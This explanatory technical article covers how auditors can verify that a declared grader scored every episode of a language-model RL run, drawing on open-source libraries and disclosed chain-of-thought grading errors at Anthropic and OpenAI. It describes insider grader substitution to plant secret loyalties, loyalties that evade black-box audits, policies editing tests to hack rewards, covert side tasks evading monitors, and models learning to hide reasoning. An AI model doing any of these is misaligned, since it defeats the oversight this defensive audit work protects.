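# How to attest that the declared grader scored every episode of a reinforcement learning run

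## What would have to be true for the declared grader to have been used throughout?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies that build large language models use it after the initial training on text to improve mathematics, programming and tool use, and to shape how a model treats its users. Much of the finished model's character therefore depends on what the scoring system rewarded.

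A developer can tell outsiders which scoring system it uses and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. An auditor who has that fingerprint still has to find out whether that system alone produced the scores used to train the model. Similarly, a financial auditor who has a company's approved price list must still check whether the invoices match it.

### One step of training

The policy is the model being trained. An episode is one attempt by the policy at one task, from the prompt to the end of its answer or actions. A grader returns a score for the episode. The reward is the number that the training update uses, and it often differs from the score because developers rescale scores or add penalties.

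GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has the policy answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers with one another. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO drops the critic, as *A Brief Overview* (2026) explains, and measures each answer against the rest of its group. For a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

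A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The update makes the tokens (word fragments) of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage.

One false score can change the training signal for a whole group of answers. Suppose four of sixteen answers to a programming problem pass the tests and earn 1, while the other twelve fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If somebody changes the reward of one failing answer to 1, its advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.48. The advantage of each answer that did pass falls to +1.48, and that of each remaining failure falls to −0.67. If all sixteen answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and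 the group provides no training signal.

Developers vary this formula. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), on a large language model from China, gives the formula above, with groups of 32, for the stage that trained reasoning. For the stage that trained the model to act as an agent, the report gives a version that subtracts the mean but omits the division.

In either version, the update receives only numbers. A reward of 1 from a unit test changes the policy in exactly the same way as a reward of 1 that somebody typed into a database.

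### Three kinds of grader

A reward model is a neural network that outputs a score for how good an answer is. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says developers usually build one by adding a small layer that outputs a single score to a language model, then training the model on pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred. The training fits only the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding the same constant to every score does not affect the training loss.

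An AI judge is a language model that receives the episode with instructions and replies in text, and software reads a score from the reply. In one experiment in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), the open model Qwen3-14B rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the software rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1. Many developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to assess one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the resulting reward as a weighted sum, r = Σ w_k · s_k, where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is that criterion's weight.

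A checking program is ordinary code that scores by rule. For programming tasks, it usually runs unit tests, which are small programs that try the submitted code on known cases.

Large runs mix rules, reward models and judges, and *GLM-5* explains why. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models are efficient and give steady scores, but a policy can exploit them more easily. Judges are harder to exploit but noisier.

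The declared grader is the one the developer has named to the auditor. The declaration must cover the grader's weights, code, prompt and settings, and the inputs it may receive. Any other source of scores used in its place is a substitute grader, whether someone put it there or it was the result of a fault.

### An example run

Suppose a hypothetical run lasts 2,000 steps. In each step, the policy gives 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, which makes 4,096 episodes per step and 8,192,000 in all. The number of episodes per step is realistic, since *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) also used 256 prompts with 16 answers each to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The division of labour among graders is invented.

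| Grader | Share of episodes | Episodes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 50% | 4,096,000 | 256,000 |
| AI judge | 30% | 2,457,600 | 153,600 |
| Unit tests | 20% | 1,638,400 | 102,400 |

All sixteen answers to a prompt go to the same grader because GRPO compares them with each other. The three graders stay fixed throughout the run. The substitution rate, ε, is the fraction of episodes scored by something other than the declared grader. At ε = 0.1%, a substitute would have scored 8,192 episodes, or about four per step.

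### Hashes, Merkle trees, signatures and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash, which is 32 bytes for the common standard SHA-256. Even a small change to the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits the publisher to one file without revealing its contents.

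A Merkle tree does the same for a large set of records. Software hashes each record, then hashes the results together in pairs, repeating until a single value, the root, remains. A published root is a commitment to the whole set, so anyone can detect a later change. Someone who holds the root can confirm that a given record belongs to the set using only a few intermediate hashes (23 for the 8,192,000 episodes of the example run).

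To make a digital signature, the holder of a private key computes a value from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this key signed exactly this message, but the signature is not evidence that the message is true. A server could issue a receipt, which is a signed statement that a given grader returned a given score for a given episode.

Remote attestation lets a distant party learn which software a machine is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the machine, which hashes the software loaded into it and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The distant party compares the signed hash with the hash it expects.

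### What a weight hash leaves open

A machine can hold the right file without using it, and the *INTELLECT-2* run had to guard against this. Volunteers lent their machines to generate the episodes. Each machine downloaded the latest policy weights, computed their SHA-256 hash and compared it with the reference value from the training nodes. This check caught corrupted downloads but could not show that the machine then ran those weights, so Jaghouar and colleagues also required a proof for every generated sequence. The proof was a compact record of the model's internal states, which a trusted validator recomputed and compared. A developer's own servers could likewise hold the declared grader without using it to score the episodes, and in that case the party that might cheat also runs the servers.

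Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend periodically checking that a deployed model matches a reference hash, ideally over a hardware-enforced channel. They add that such checks are much harder during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no stable reference. A frozen grader, unlike the policy, has a stable reference throughout training. But the survey of rubric-guided training includes systems whose rubric generator or evaluator also evolves, and their developers would have to declare every version and the training steps in which it was used.

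The claim that the declared grader scored the run has four parts: identity, input, completeness and use. Each can fail while the other three hold, so even a perfect check of the grader's weights would verify only part of the claim.

Identity means that the declared weights or code produced the score. An older checkpoint of the same reward model fails this condition, as does a copy with its weights rounded to save memory, unless the declaration allows such a copy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports a prototype that checks that outputs from the company's models in service come from a specific set of weights.

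Input means that the grader received the episode the policy actually produced, under the declared prompt and settings, and nothing it should not have received. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* incidentally shows that a hash of the judge's weights cannot verify this. The judge compared answers with a reference answer in one arm of the experiment, and scored them against a rubric that the same model had written beforehand in another. Both arms used Qwen3-14B as the judge, so the hash would be identical. An insider could also change the rewards without changing the hash by adding one line to the judge's prompt or setting a single rubric weight w_k to zero.

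Completeness means that identity and input hold for every episode, so that ε is zero. Spot checks on a server give little evidence about the hours between them. Ordinary engineering also sends some episodes to other graders. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), for instance, a router picks the type of grader for each episode, and an AI judge steps in when a rule-based check fails to execute. That fallback is part of the declared grader if the developer declares it. Otherwise, every episode that uses it adds to ε. Discarded episodes matter too. Jaghouar and colleagues kept sampling until they had a full batch of answers with non-zero advantages, so the scores also decided which groups entered training. A substitute grader that gave all sixteen answers to a prompt the same score could remove that prompt from training without leaving any false rewards in the batch.

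The declared grader was used on an episode if the policy trained on the score it returned, changed only by the declared processing. *INTELLECT-2* subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for each token by which an answer missed its requested length, so a correct answer that ran 1,000 tokens over earned a reward of 0.7 instead of 1. That processing is legitimate, but it means an auditor cannot check use just by looking for the grader's number in the update. Somebody with access to the stored scores could swap two of them within a group without changing the group's average. A developer could also run the declared grader on all 8,192,000 episodes, keep a signed receipt for each, and train on different numbers.

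The claim is also limited to training stages that use a grader. The last training stage in *GLM-5* does not use one. It computes the advantage from the gap between the probabilities that the policy and an earlier "teacher" model assign to each token. A developer could prove all four parts for its graded stages without showing anything about a stage like this.

### The insider

The threat is an employee with write access to the training system who wants the model to acquire a goal or loyalty that the developer has not declared. Write access means being able to edit the code that sends episodes to graders, the configuration that selects a grader, or the stored scores. The employee could install a substitute that gives the same scores as the declared grader on almost every episode and differs only when an answer helps or harms a chosen beneficiary. Auditors should assume that the employee knows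 what they check and can choose when to act. The employee cannot break SHA-256 or forge a signature without the key, but someone who helps run the cluster may well hold the key.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks on AI systems as moderately likely. They single out executives, who can often override security controls, and junior engineers, who have hands-on access to training pipelines and attract less notice. Most of their analysis concerns poisoned training data and swapped model weights. The attack they describe that is most like substituting a grader is replacing the software that removes poisoned data with a less accurate version. The insider could also be an AI model, since Anthropic lists AI models among those who might manipulate its training.

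Analysts of AI-enabled power grabs care because a secret loyalty, once installed, could spread. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a sequence in which a company hands most of its AI research to its own models, a secretly loyal model tampers with the training of its successors, and eventually every system the company builds serves the same person. According to the note, such attacks could be catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. In October 2026 Anthropic said it was plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

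If auditors could reliably find a hidden loyalty in the finished model, the history of its scores would matter less. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether they can. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician under narrow conditions and to behave normally otherwise. The trained behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met the conditions. Auditors using five techniques that question or prompt the model from outside found nothing at any size, even when they knew the activating condition. When they instead knew the politician's identity but not the condition, the highest success rate for any technique on any of the three models was 17%.

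The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written example conversations, so it does not establish that a substitute grader could install the same loyalty. It is still relevant to where an auditor should look, because Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data, where an AI monitor picked out poisoned conversations even when they were a small share of the total. A substitute grader would add no conversations, since the policy writes all the text and the attacker changes only the scores.

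Honest mistakes can cause all the same departures. For example, a server might restart with last month's weights, or a configuration error might expose the policy's private reasoning to a grader that should not receive it. When Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, it found one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch" through the signatures. Accidental errors do not adapt to the audit, so a check that reliably finds them may still miss tampering by someone who has read the audit plan.

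Reward hacking is a separate problem. *GLM-5* describes it as the policy exploiting superficial patterns instead of improving its real ability. Jaghouar and colleagues gave no partial credit for passing some of a problem's unit tests because they feared the policy would memorise the public ones. In such cases, the declared grader still ran on the declared input for every episode, and its scores trained the model. All four parts of the claim are true, and the fault lies in the grader the developer chose.

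## Where between an episode and its score could another grader answer?

A finished episode passes through several programs, together called the serving path, before it receives a reward. A client requests a score, a router picks a server, a grader on that server reads the episode, and further code handles failures and adjusts the result. Any of these programs can supply the score in place of the declared grader, usually for a mundane reason. For example, a server times out and the code that handles timeouts returns 0.

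Frontier developers keep their serving paths private, but three open-source systems have public documentation detailed enough to follow an episode through them.

### How verl picks a grader

verl is an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. Ding (2026), in *Reward Loop*, describes its route from episode to reward. A manager splits each batch of episodes among reward workers, which score them in parallel. Each worker reads the configuration to find out how. If the configuration names a custom scoring function, the worker calls that function. Otherwise it uses the reward model if someone has switched one on, and a built-in rule if not. The custom function takes precedence even when the declared reward model is loaded and ready.

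Each reward model server registers with a router, which spreads requests among the servers. The scoring function calls a single address, and in Ding's examples it passes on a score with no record of which server produced it.

Suppose the reward model in the example run has eight servers, and one restarts with last month's weights and nobody notices for 100 steps. It would score about 25,600 episodes, or 0.3% of the run. If the router assigns answers to servers without regard to their prompt, roughly two of the sixteen answers in each group would get a stale score. If the older checkpoint rated everything half a point higher, GRPO would favour whichever answers went to the stale server.

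For an AI judge, the developer has to write the scoring function. Ding's example fills in a prompt template, sends it at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the judge's replies vary between calls, and reads a whole number from the end of the reply. If it finds no number, the score is 0. Another example sends the episode to OpenAI's public service, so the developer has no weights to hash. The grader may also receive less of the episode than the auditor assumes. When an episode consists of several outputs, verl's default managers score only the last one, so the declaration should state how much of the episode the grader receives.

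### When the grader does not answer

VeRL-Omni extends verl to models that generate images and audio, and it can send each result to a scorer on another machine. According to VeRL-Omni's *Using an External HTTP Scorer Service* (2026, last updated in September), the client makes up to three attempts of 120 seconds each. It retries after connection failures, timeouts and some server errors, but gives up at once if the reply is malformed. If the client gets no valid score, training stops when the "required" setting is true. By default the setting is false, and the software records a score of 0 and continues.

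A 0 recorded because a scorer failed looks exactly like a 0 the scorer gave. The failure is even harder to spot when a developer combines several scorers, because only the failed scorer's part of the total drops to 0. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, an image that both scorers would rate 1 gets 0.6 if the second one fails.

The VeRL-Omni client's handling of failures changed within months. In an earlier VeRL-Omni source file (2026), the client made one attempt, and if the server returned an error, the client logged a message and returned 0. VeRL-Omni's July 2026 page on the client mentions neither retries nor the "required" setting. By October, according to VeRL-Omni's *Reward Interface* (2026), the client raised an error on failure and left the calling code to handle it. The function kept the same name throughout, so a declaration that names the scorer but not the software version doesn't specify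 how a failure affects the reward.

VeRL-Omni can also score each sample as soon as it is finished, by sending it to a randomly chosen reward worker. In the code included in VeRL-Omni's *Async Reward for Diffusion Training* (2026), the trainer skips its own scoring if the batch arrives with scores already attached. The code checks whether scores are present but not where they came from, so an auditor needs a separate record of their origin.

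NeMo Gym, a library of training environments from the chip company NVIDIA, includes one in which a judge decides whether the policy complied with a safe request or wrongly refused it. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the software searches the judge's reply for two labels and gives a reward of 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. If it finds neither label, it gives a configurable reward, set to 0.5 in the example. It also gives 0.5 when the call to the judge fails, but the documentation tells developers of new environments to distinguish a failed call from a reply with neither label.

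A shared function can write failed judge calls to a separate file, leave them out of the averages and keep the policy's answer so that a judge can score it later. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge* treats a failed call as "a distinct outcome, not a wrong answer". But the record of the failure still carries a reward of 0.0 next to its failure tag, so an auditor should confirm that the trainer reads the tag.

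NeMo Gym's configuration also names the server that hosts the judge. NVIDIA's tutorial sets this to the policy's server to avoid running a second model. This is harmless in a demonstration, but in a training run it could make the policy its own grader, with weights that change at every step. Another environment sends its judge calls to an outside server if an environment variable (a setting stored outside the program's files) is set. An auditor who hashes only the code and configuration files would miss this change of server.

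### What a default score does to the update

In the earlier GRPO group, four of sixteen programs pass their tests. If the grader times out on one of the four and the software records 0, that program's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.48, and the update makes a correct answer less likely. The advantage of each of the other three passing programs rises to +2.08.

A default of 0.5 also rewards or punishes an answer, depending on how the other answers in its group scored. Suppose four of sixteen answers comply with a safe request and the judge call fails on one of the twelve refusals. The 0.5 changes that refusal's advantage from −0.58 to +0.51. If twelve comply instead and the call fails on one of them, the 0.5 changes that answer's advantage from +0.58 to −0.51.

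*Code-A1* (2026), which describes the joint training of one model that writes code and another that writes tests, gives a reason to think a default reward of 0 is harmless. Its system tries an unresponsive sandbox (the isolated environment that runs the code) up to five times, waiting 60 seconds between attempts, and then gives a reward of 0. According to the paper, the samples in a group share the same reward, so every advantage is zero. This is correct when the whole group fails together, but when the sandbox fails on one answer and works for the other fifteen, the arithmetic above applies.

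### Where to look, and what to check

An undeclared source of scores can enter at eight points on the serving path.

| Point of entry | What can happen there | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Grader registration | A server with other weights joins the router | Compare the router's list of servers with the declared hashes at every change |
| Routing rules | A rule sends some tasks to another grader | Work out from the declared rules where each episode should have gone, and compare with the log |
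| Version rollouts | Old and new versions answer side by side during an upgrade | Send the same fixed episodes to every server before and after each restart |
| Retries | A later attempt reaches a different server or draws a different verdict | Log every attempt with its server and reply |
| Timeouts and defaults | A constant replaces the missing score | Match every score to a reply from a grader, starting with scores equal to the default |
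| Judge's prompt | Someone edits the template, or software cuts the episode short | Rebuild the full prompt from the declared template and compare its hash with the one sent |
| Score post-processing | A weight, penalty or overwrite changes the number | Recompute the reward from the separate component scores |
| Rule for dropping episodes | Episodes vanish before the update | Reconcile the number generated with the number trained on and the number dropped, with a reason for each drop |

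Post-processing needs the component scores because a total can hide which of them is wrong. NVIDIA's *multi reward verification* recommends separate components partly for this reason.

Several of these checks compare counts. vLLM, an open-source project for serving language models, offers developers a router that removes servers that fail health checks and retries their requests elsewhere. The router also publishes request counts and error rates. If the log of the example run contains 2,457,600 judge verdicts but the judge's servers handled only 2,400,000 requests, then at least 57,600 verdicts came from somewhere else, assuming one request per verdict. A judge that scores a rubric item by item makes several requests per verdict. An insider may be able to edit both the log and the request counts. Signed receipts from the grader would be harder to alter.

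### How often infrastructure has changed scores

Published failure rates for coding agents are far above the 0.1% used as a benchmark in the example run. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes training a coding model whose reward improved slowly and whose runs sometimes crashed. The team first blamed the learning algorithm, but an audit of a sample of early episodes then found that about 16% contained at least one sandbox fault. Full disks caused timeouts that invalidated 6–7% of episodes. In a separate fault, settings loaded at startup overrode the system's own, so some graders read the wrong values and flipped the rewards of another 6–7% of samples.

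The flipped rewards matter most here, because the grader's code could have matched its published hash the whole time. Repairs brought each of these two problems below 1% and the overall error rate below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times rarer. An error rate of 1% on the unit tests in the example run would still mean 16,384 wrong rewards, twice as many as a substitute would supply at ε = 0.1%.

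In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured several ways rewards failed to reflect the work they were supposed to score. They trained a coding model through three harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its tools and manage its context. The rates below were measured before they added defences. The right-hand column applies the four-part claim to their list.

| Failure | Incidence | Part of the claim that fails |
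|---|---|---|
| Policy reads the fix in the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | None (reward hacking) |
| Policy downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | None (reward hacking) |
| Policy edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Identity |
| Grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Input |
| Grader needs network access | Not measured | Input |
| Repository build is incomplete | Not measured | Input |

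A policy that edits the tests has replaced part of its own grader, with no insider involved. Du and colleagues responded by withholding the tests until grading and undoing any edits to them. When the grader applies the reference fix, it grades the task's official solution instead of the policy's work, so the score doesn't depend on what the policy did.

Default zeros distorted the validation results in the same experiments. When a harness failure lost a validation task, the software scored it as 0. Counting only the tasks that ran changed the results of four training setups by between 0.6 and 5.2 percentage points. The first validation pass in each setup tested the same model, so those four results should have agreed. They differed by up to 2.4 points with the zeros included and by at most 0.8 without them.

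A grader's verdict can also depend on how busy its machine is. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast programs, so the grader had to time them. When they reran unchanged code on the same tests on the training machines, where it competed with other work, its speed ranking against a fixed set of human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. Timings still drifted after they switched to a separate cluster. Correcting for that drift raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

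Most unit tests have time limits, even though they do not reward speed, so a program close to the limit could pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Strict limits also affect what the policy learns. When Chambon and colleagues set time limits relative to human solutions, the models wrote more fast programs, but their rate of correct programs fell by roughly 17–27%. An auditor should treat the time limit and the type of machine as part of the declared grader.

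### Dropping failed episodes

The usual alternative to a default score is masking, which means leaving a failed episode out of the update. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained general-purpose agents and excluded any episode with an explicit sandbox failure, such as a failed startup, from both the group's average and the update. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) did the same for a coding agent when a container (a packaged sandbox) failed to start.

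The reward formula in *SWE-Master* masks an episode with a broken container and also gives it a reward of 0, although according to the text such episodes are excluded from reward computation. Each problem had four attempts, and an attempt's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the others. With two passes, one failure and one broken container, a passing attempt has an advantage of 0.5 if the software ignores the broken container and 0.67 if it includes that 0 in the average. An auditor would have to read the code or recompute the advantages to know which happened.

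Masking generally does less damage than a default of 0. Suppose that, when the sandbox works, a policy's thorough approach to a task succeeds 80% of the time and its quick approach succeeds 60% of the time. The thorough approach has long test runs that break the sandbox in 30% of attempts, while the quick approach breaks it in 5%. With a default of 0, the average reward is 0.56 for the thorough approach and 0.57 for the quick one, so the policy learns to be quick. With masking, the averages are 0.8 and 0.6, so it learns to be thorough.

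But masking also affects what the policy learns, because failures are not random. In the LEGO-RL runs with the OpenHands harness, half of all gradings took 4.1 seconds or less, while the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes. Any time limit therefore removes mostly slow tasks, and the policy gets less training on them. Masking also means that behaviour that causes failures can go unpenalised. A program that exhausts the sandbox's memory may earn no reward, but it also earns no penalty if the software classes the crash as an infrastructure fault. *ClawGym II* also drops episodes that branch too many times, on the grounds that they usually contain repeated or failed generation, so the policy gets no signal against what it did in them.

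Developers differ on which episodes count as faults and which as failures. Du and colleagues excluded episodes that ran out of clock time, but kept the grader's verdict on those that reached a limit on turns or tokens. *SWE-Master* grades the unfinished work in all three cases and halves the reward. The researchers adopted this rule because, early on, about 20% of episodes ran out of time, turns or tokens before the policy submitted anything, and all of them scored 0. When the researchers later tested the unsubmitted code, 24.3% of it solved the task, which means that roughly one episode in twenty had contained a correct solution but earned no reward.

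Whoever writes the rule for dropping episodes has some control over what the policy learns, even if every score is correct. An auditor can test the rule by running the declared grader on the dropped episodes afterwards. SWE-Master reports a similar check. If the dropped episodes score very differently from comparable ones that were kept, the rule was selecting on something besides chance.

### Can a run do without undeclared fallbacks?

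The simplest policy is to stop training whenever a grader fails, so that a failure is never recorded as a score of 0. LightRFT, a training library from the open-source group OpenDILab, raises an error after a set number of failed attempts (five by default), according to OpenDILab's *remote rm utils*. VeRL-Omni does the same when "required" is set to true.

The objection is that a long run cannot halt at every timeout. If one call in 10,000 failed after all its retries, the example run would stop about 819 times, or once every two or three steps. At one failure in a million, it would stop about eight times. Three attempts per call would achieve that rate if each attempt failed independently 1% of the time, but failures tend to come together. NVIDIA lists an overloaded judge as the likely cause of timeouts during large batches, and an overloaded judge will probably fail the second attempt too.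 Stopping also loses a lot of time. In the LEGO-RL runs with OpenHands, an average episode took 15 minutes, and the trainer already spent 41% of its time waiting for episodes.

This is a good argument for carrying on, but it does not justify making up a score. A frozen grader gives an episode the same score an hour later, apart from any randomness in the grader, so the software can queue the episode and grade it when the server recovers. The queue cannot be long, because the policy keeps changing and old episodes become less useful for training it. Du and colleagues trained on episodes that were at most one policy version old, and Chambon and colleagues discarded anything older than 30 updates. The software can drop an episode that misses the deadline and record the reason.

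Some developers will still want a fallback that returns a score, such as the backup AI judge in AgentOmnia. They can declare it as a separate grader, with its own hash, inputs and conditions of use. A constant score needs to be declared too, since a rule like "returns 0 after three timeouts" is also a grader. But declaring every grader isn't enough, because the developer could then truthfully claim that declared graders scored every episode even if the constant had scored a third of them.

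The declaration therefore needs a cap, and the software should log every use and stop the run when the total exceeds it. A cap of 0.1% would be reasonable for a reward model that reads text and returns a number. It would be unrealistic for coding agents at present, since Du and colleagues excluded between 2.4% and 7.1% of episodes, depending on the harness. For coding agents, it is better to drop failed episodes and cap the drops at a few percent. The cap should also apply to each type of task separately. In the example run, 0.1% of all episodes is enough to cover every answer to 512 prompts, which could be all the prompts on one sensitive subject.

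Comparing fallback rates across task types would reveal that kind of concentration, but the comparison is easy to get wrong if failures aren't independent. Suppose 0.1% of the judge's episodes use a fallback, and one topic makes up 1% of the judge's episodes, or 24,576. About 25 fallbacks would be normal for that topic. If failures were independent, 96 fallbacks would be about fourteen standard deviations above that average, which would be strong evidence of concentration. If failures instead hit all sixteen answers to a prompt at once, 96 fallbacks are only six bad groups, where one or two would be normal. Six or more bad groups would occur by chance in about one in 200 topics.

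Exclusion rates can also differ widely between task types for innocent reasons. The rates in LEGO-RL varied threefold on the same sandbox system, and episodes in the OpenHands run doubled in length during training, which would push more of them past a time limit. An auditor should compare tasks of similar length on the same harness, count failed groups as well as failed episodes, and regrade the affected episodes before suspecting anyone.

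## Have graders in real training runs departed from the rules set for them?

The faults described so far come from open-source libraries and published research runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed grading errors in the training of models they released. In each case, graders received the policy's private reasoning, which the developer had meant to withhold. Such an error would make the input part of the four-part claim false.

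### Why developers keep reasoning away from graders

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read it for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test, but this works only if training has not taught the model to leave such plans out.

A grader that receives the reasoning can teach a policy to stop mentioning cheating. Suppose all sixteen programs in a GRPO group are equally good, but the reasoning behind one of them considers cheating. A grader that receives only the programs gives them all the same score, and the group provides no training signal. A grader that also receives the reasoning might deduct 0.1 from that one score. The program's advantage would then be −3.87, and the update would make similar remarks less likely, though the policy could be just as inclined to cheat as before. A deduction of 0.01 would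 have the same effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5, clarifying that it still followed its rule against training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI has a looser aim of avoiding "strong optimization pressure" applied directly to chains of thought. An auditor can check whether a grader received the chain of thought, but would have to judge whether the resulting pressure was strong. A declaration should therefore list the chain of thought as a forbidden input.

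### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, disclosed a breach in which a technical error let the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes occurred disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. In the example run, the same rate would affect fewer than 820 episodes.

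The system card gives no separate estimate of the harm, but it mentions the error alongside a test for hidden codes in the reasoning. Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on 11,000 samples of Opus 4.6's mathematical reasoning and another on paraphrases of them. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the original wording probably carried no hidden information that the model needed. The test could not show whether the model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning. It also used a version of the model from before training ended, so it may have missed some late episodes with the error. Anthropic expected the final model to give similar results.

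In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger error. Reward code had received the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and in some cases reward models had too. The affected episodes came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering environments. In the example run, 8% would be 655,360 episodes.

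The same error had affected two released models, Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figure of less than 0.01% that Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 in February therefore covered only one of two faults that exposed that model's reasoning. Presumably nobody had found the second fault yet. *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*, from the newsletter Natural20, noted that the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, also disclosed the error. It affected 7.8% of Opus 4.7's episodes.

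Anthropic does not say when the larger error began or ended, or how staff found it, so the list of affected models is the best available measure of how long it lasted. Before training, Anthropic also checked its environments for exploitable rewards and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. During training, it monitored the policy's episodes, and a key part of that monitoring reliably caught about 90% of the reward hacks in a test set. But as Anthropic describes them, these checks look for bad tasks and bad behaviour by the policy, so they could miss an episode in which the policy behaved perfectly but the grader received the policy's reasoning.

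Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview, but thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at reasoning out of view or keeping secrets. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. In transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. This rise cannot be attributed to the error, because Mythos Preview was generally much more capable and the same error had affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that the process errors it had found posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

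A harsher assessment from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, argues that the earlier, smaller error should have prompted Anthropic to rework its development process. In an older episode, graders had also received the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood Research speculates that many teams were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

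In the same post, Redwood Research thanks Anthropic for reporting the errors openly enough for outsiders to examine them. It also says the errors do not represent Anthropic's safety work in general, because the company's argument that its models were safe did not rely much on readable reasoning. Redwood is more worried about later systems, because if AI models do most of the development work, people will have less time to check it, and a developer that misjudges what its training rewarded will also misjudge its safety tests.

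### OpenAI's error

In that post on Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently not putting training pressure on its models' reasoning. OpenAI then disclosed in May 2026 that graders had received the reasoning during part of the training of several released models. Redwood is a specialist group that follows these companies closely, but nothing visible from outside had corrected its belief before the disclosure.

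OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects when training uses a model's reasoning, and running it over past training runs. This account comes from Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses a draft OpenAI shared before publication. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer could not tell how much of the model's reinforcement learning that percentage referred to, so it is uncertain how long the breach lasted. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had trained and released more than one model before the disclosure.

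OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research mostly agreed. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

### How far the evidence of low harm goes

OpenAI first compared the scores of a grader that received the reasoning with those of one that did not. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different prompts. Redwood Research accepts that this rules out a large effect. But changing a prompt slightly might alter 3% of verdicts, and that much noise would hide a 1% change caused by access to the reasoning.

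OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score comes from the paper *monitoring monitorability*, which had already listed accidental training pressure as one way reasoning could become less informative. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI reran the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected too, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

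As a third source of evidence, OpenAI ran experiments in which it let graders use the model's reasoning and looked for changes in that reasoning. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood Research found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Other properties, especially rare ones, might change faster.

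The reviewer gives an example that would fit all the published evidence. Suppose the policy mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those. Affected episodes are 1.5% of the total, so that is 15 in every million episodes (the review prints a figure ten times too high), or about 123 in the example run. The policy could learn to stop mentioning the wish without otherwise changing its reasoning, and neither the comparison of graders nor the monitorability score would show anything unusual.

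Whether so few episodes could teach the policy anything depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI keeps confidential. The reviewer supposed a run of ten trillion tokens in which access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores. That would mean up to 1.5 billion tokens of training with pressure on the reasoning, possibly more than in almost any published experiment on the subject. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the power-seeking scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer put the chance that the error had suppressed remarks of this kind at perhaps 3%.

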